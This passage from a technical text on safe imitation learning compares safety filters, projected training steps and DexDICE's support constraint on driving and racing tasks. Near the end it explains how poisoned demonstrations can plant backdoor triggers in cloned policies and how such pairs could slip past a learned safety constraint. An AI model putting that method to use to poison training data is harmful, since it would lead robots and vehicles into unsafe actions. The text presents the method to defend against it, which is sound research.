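Projection at run time changes which states the agent reaches, and the policy has not learned what to do in the new ones. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) illustrates this with a car following another. The demonstrator always keeps the same speed and a safe distance. The imitator does the same, but has a small probability of accelerating at each step. When it accelerates, inertia carries it dangerously close to the car ahead, but it has learned to drop back to the demonstrator's position.

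Now suppose an engineer adds a filter that forbids the dangerous state. Once the car has accelerated, the filter allows it only to change to the hard shoulder. The imitator never went there in training, so it has no data on how to return and stays there for the rest of the drive.

If the car has a 1 percent chance of accelerating at each step, the unfiltered imitator spends about 3 of every 100 steps away from the demonstrator's position, including about one in which it is dangerously close. The filtered imitator spends 37 of every 100 steps away from that position, almost all of them on the hard shoulder. The filter prevents the dangerous state, but the agent imitates the demonstrator much less closely. If the hard shoulder has dangers that the filter does not check for, the agent is also less safe.

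Geiger and Straehle prove how the loss depends on the number of steps $T$. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the largest total variation distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's visits to state-action pairs after training, and let $c$ be the highest cost of a single step. If the filter is part of the policy during training, the difference in total cost from the demonstrator is at most

$$2\varepsilon Tc.$$

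If the engineer adds the filter only afterwards, the difference can be as large as a constant times

$$\min\{\varepsilon T^2,\;T\}\,c.$$

It grows with the square of the task's length $T$ until it reaches the order of $Tc$, the maximum total cost over $T$ steps. A matching upper bound shows that it never grows faster than $T^2$. The proof applies to finite problems where the demonstrator is always safe and the filter changes only actions the demonstrator never takes. The linear result also assumes that training brings the filtered policy close to the demonstrator. The method does this by running the policy in a simulator during training, which an offline method such as DexDICE cannot do.

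The difference was small in practice. Geiger and Straehle trained policies on about 1,500 car journeys that drones filmed above a motorway. After four seconds of driving, adding the filter only at the end increased the distance from the real driver's position by 1 to 5 percent. The filtered policies never crashed or left the road, while the same kind of policy without a filter did so in 11 to 13 percent of attempts. A loss that grows with $T^2$ has little time to become visible in four seconds, and the hard-shoulder example is a deliberate worst case. DexDICE's projection also lowered the average return only slightly. It moves actions towards demonstrated pairs, which should lead to states with data more often than a filter that considers only collisions.

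Geiger and Straehle's filter uses a known model of the car, rather than demonstrations, to determine which actions are safe. It assumes worst-case behaviour from the vehicles ahead, within limits on their speed and acceleration. It counts an action as safe if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by braking hard or swerving. To cover a continuous range of actions, it tests a few and uses a limit on how much the clearance can change as the action changes. For example, if a tested action leaves 2 metres of clearance, and each unit of acceleration changes the clearance by at most 4 metres, then every action within half a unit of the tested one is also safe.

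The car also stores the last escape manoeuvre it checked. If it finds no safe action at the next step, it carries out that manoeuvre. A car that has a safe action at the start therefore stays safe for the whole period, provided the model and the worst-case limits are right. The experiment ignored vehicles behind the car and left out starting positions that were already unsafe.

### Learning from an unsafe expert

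If the demonstrations are themselves unsafe, the designer needs another source of information about safety. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use a model and a safety filter during training, but run the finished policy without them. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. One imitation step moves the network's actions towards the expert's.
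2. Several safety steps then move its actions towards the nearest safe ones. The nearest safe action is computed afresh before each step.

The safety steps reduce

$$\Phi(\theta)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\pi_\theta(x_i)-\Pi_i(\pi_\theta(x_i))\big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a training state and $\Pi_i(u)$ is the safe action nearest to $u$ in that state.

A simpler method adds $\Phi$ to the imitation loss as a penalty. Suppose the expert steers 3 degrees where only 1 degree is safe. With a penalty weight of 10, the sum of the two losses is smallest at 1.18 degrees, and no finite weight brings that minimum down to 1. With alternating steps, an imitation step might move the action from 1 to 1.2 degrees. If each safety step halves the excess, five safety steps bring the action back to about 1.006 degrees, and more would bring it closer to 1.

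Cao and Borrelli tested this on a simulated race car. The expert, a planning program, left the track or turned too far from the track's direction in 31 of 120 episodes. It also labelled the states that the learning policy reached, as in DAgger. The filter permitted an action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the centre line without leaving the track.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
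|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter running | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Cloning the expert | 15% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The policy cloned from the filtered expert had only safe actions to copy, but it still violated the limits in 6.7 percent of episodes. Alternating steps reduced this to 1 percent without slowing the car. Keeping the filter during the race was the only option with no violations.

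The accompanying theorem guarantees that the network's actions approach the safe set as the number of safety steps grows, provided that each step moves them fairly directly towards it. The theorem covers only the states in the training data, and its condition failed in the racing task. There, the filter corrected the actions in only 6 to 7.5 percent of the states used in the safety steps. Because all states share one network, these corrections also changed the actions in other states, and about nine-tenths of the total change fell on actions that needed no correction.

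The improvement seems to come from the data instead. An ordinary cloned policy violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes when Cao and Borrelli trained it on data collected during an alternating run, and in 110 when they trained it on data from a plain cloning run. The safety steps changed where the car drove during training, and the expert's labels in those places were safer to copy. Cao and Borrelli still recommend a run-time filter as a fallback.

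### When demonstrated does not mean safe

DexDICE needs neither a model nor a definition of danger, so its safety depends on the demonstrations labelled safe actually being safe. The support constraint strengthens this dependence because it permits a rare pair as fully as a common one. If 2 percent of the recordings labelled safe show the close pass around the lorry, the close pass counts as demonstrated. The exact solution then copies the fast drivers completely and passes close 60 percent of the time, whereas the method that minimises the sum of divergences would pass close only 23 percent of the time. The policy is trained to match people who take risks, so it will use any risky pair that someone has labelled safe by mistake.

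The threshold removes some of these mistakes, because unsafe pairs are rarer in the safe set than elsewhere and so tend to have low scores. But with $\kappa=0.01$, the threshold rejects less than 1 percent of the safe set. If 5 percent of that set is unsafe, more than four-fifths of the unsafe pairs remain permitted, even if the classifier gives them the lowest scores. A higher $\kappa$ would reject more unsafe pairs, but also more safe ones.

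Seo and colleagues replaced some of the safe recordings with unsafe ones on one simulated task with 200 safe and 200 fast recordings. DexDICE and the method that penalizes divergence from the safe demonstrations both kept cost low under moderate corruption. This is encouraging, but random mistakes in a large dataset are easier to tolerate than mistakes in a set of ten recordings or deliberately planted errors.

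Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, show that small, simple edits to demonstrations can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the cloned policy vulnerable to a fixed trigger that the attacker adds to its input. The attacker does not need access to the policy's parameters. A constraint learned from the same edited data may not help, because the trigger and the harmful action now count as a demonstrated pair. When the trigger is present, a band around the cloned action would be centred on the harmful action.

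DexDICE's classifier could even rank such a pair as especially safe. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings, and an attacker adds the pair equally often to the ten safe and ten fast ones. The pair is then 50 times as common in the safe set as in all the recordings, so it scores 0.98, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary pair. Raising $\kappa$ would not remove the pair. The designer has to control who can edit the data, or use a safety check that does not learn from the data.

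A correct label can also become wrong when the surroundings change. At 20 kilometres an hour, the vehicle in the earlier example could barely stop before a wall 2 metres away. If a wet road halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 3.9 metres to stop and cannot avoid the wall. If the recorded state contains only speed and distance, the classifier's score stays the same. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the robot operates in the same environment as the demonstrators.

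Seo and colleagues point out that when the rules change, for example because of a lower speed limit, only the safe demonstrations need new recordings or labels, and the fast ones remain usable. This is an advantage of keeping the two sets separate, but someone has to notice the change and update the data before the robot runs again.

The opposite mistake, excluding a safe pair, usually only makes the agent slower. If the threshold rejected the wide and fast pass, the car would always pass slowly. But excluding a safe pair can also remove an action that the agent needs in an emergency. Cautious drivers seldom brake hard because they seldom have to. If hard braking makes up 0.2 percent of the safe demonstrations and 2 percent of all recordings, its score is about 0.09, so it is among the first pairs the threshold rejects. A car that then meets a sudden obstacle may have no permitted action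 left. Designers can look for such cases by checking which demonstrated pairs the threshold rejects, and they can store a separately tested escape manoeuvre, as Geiger and Straehle do.
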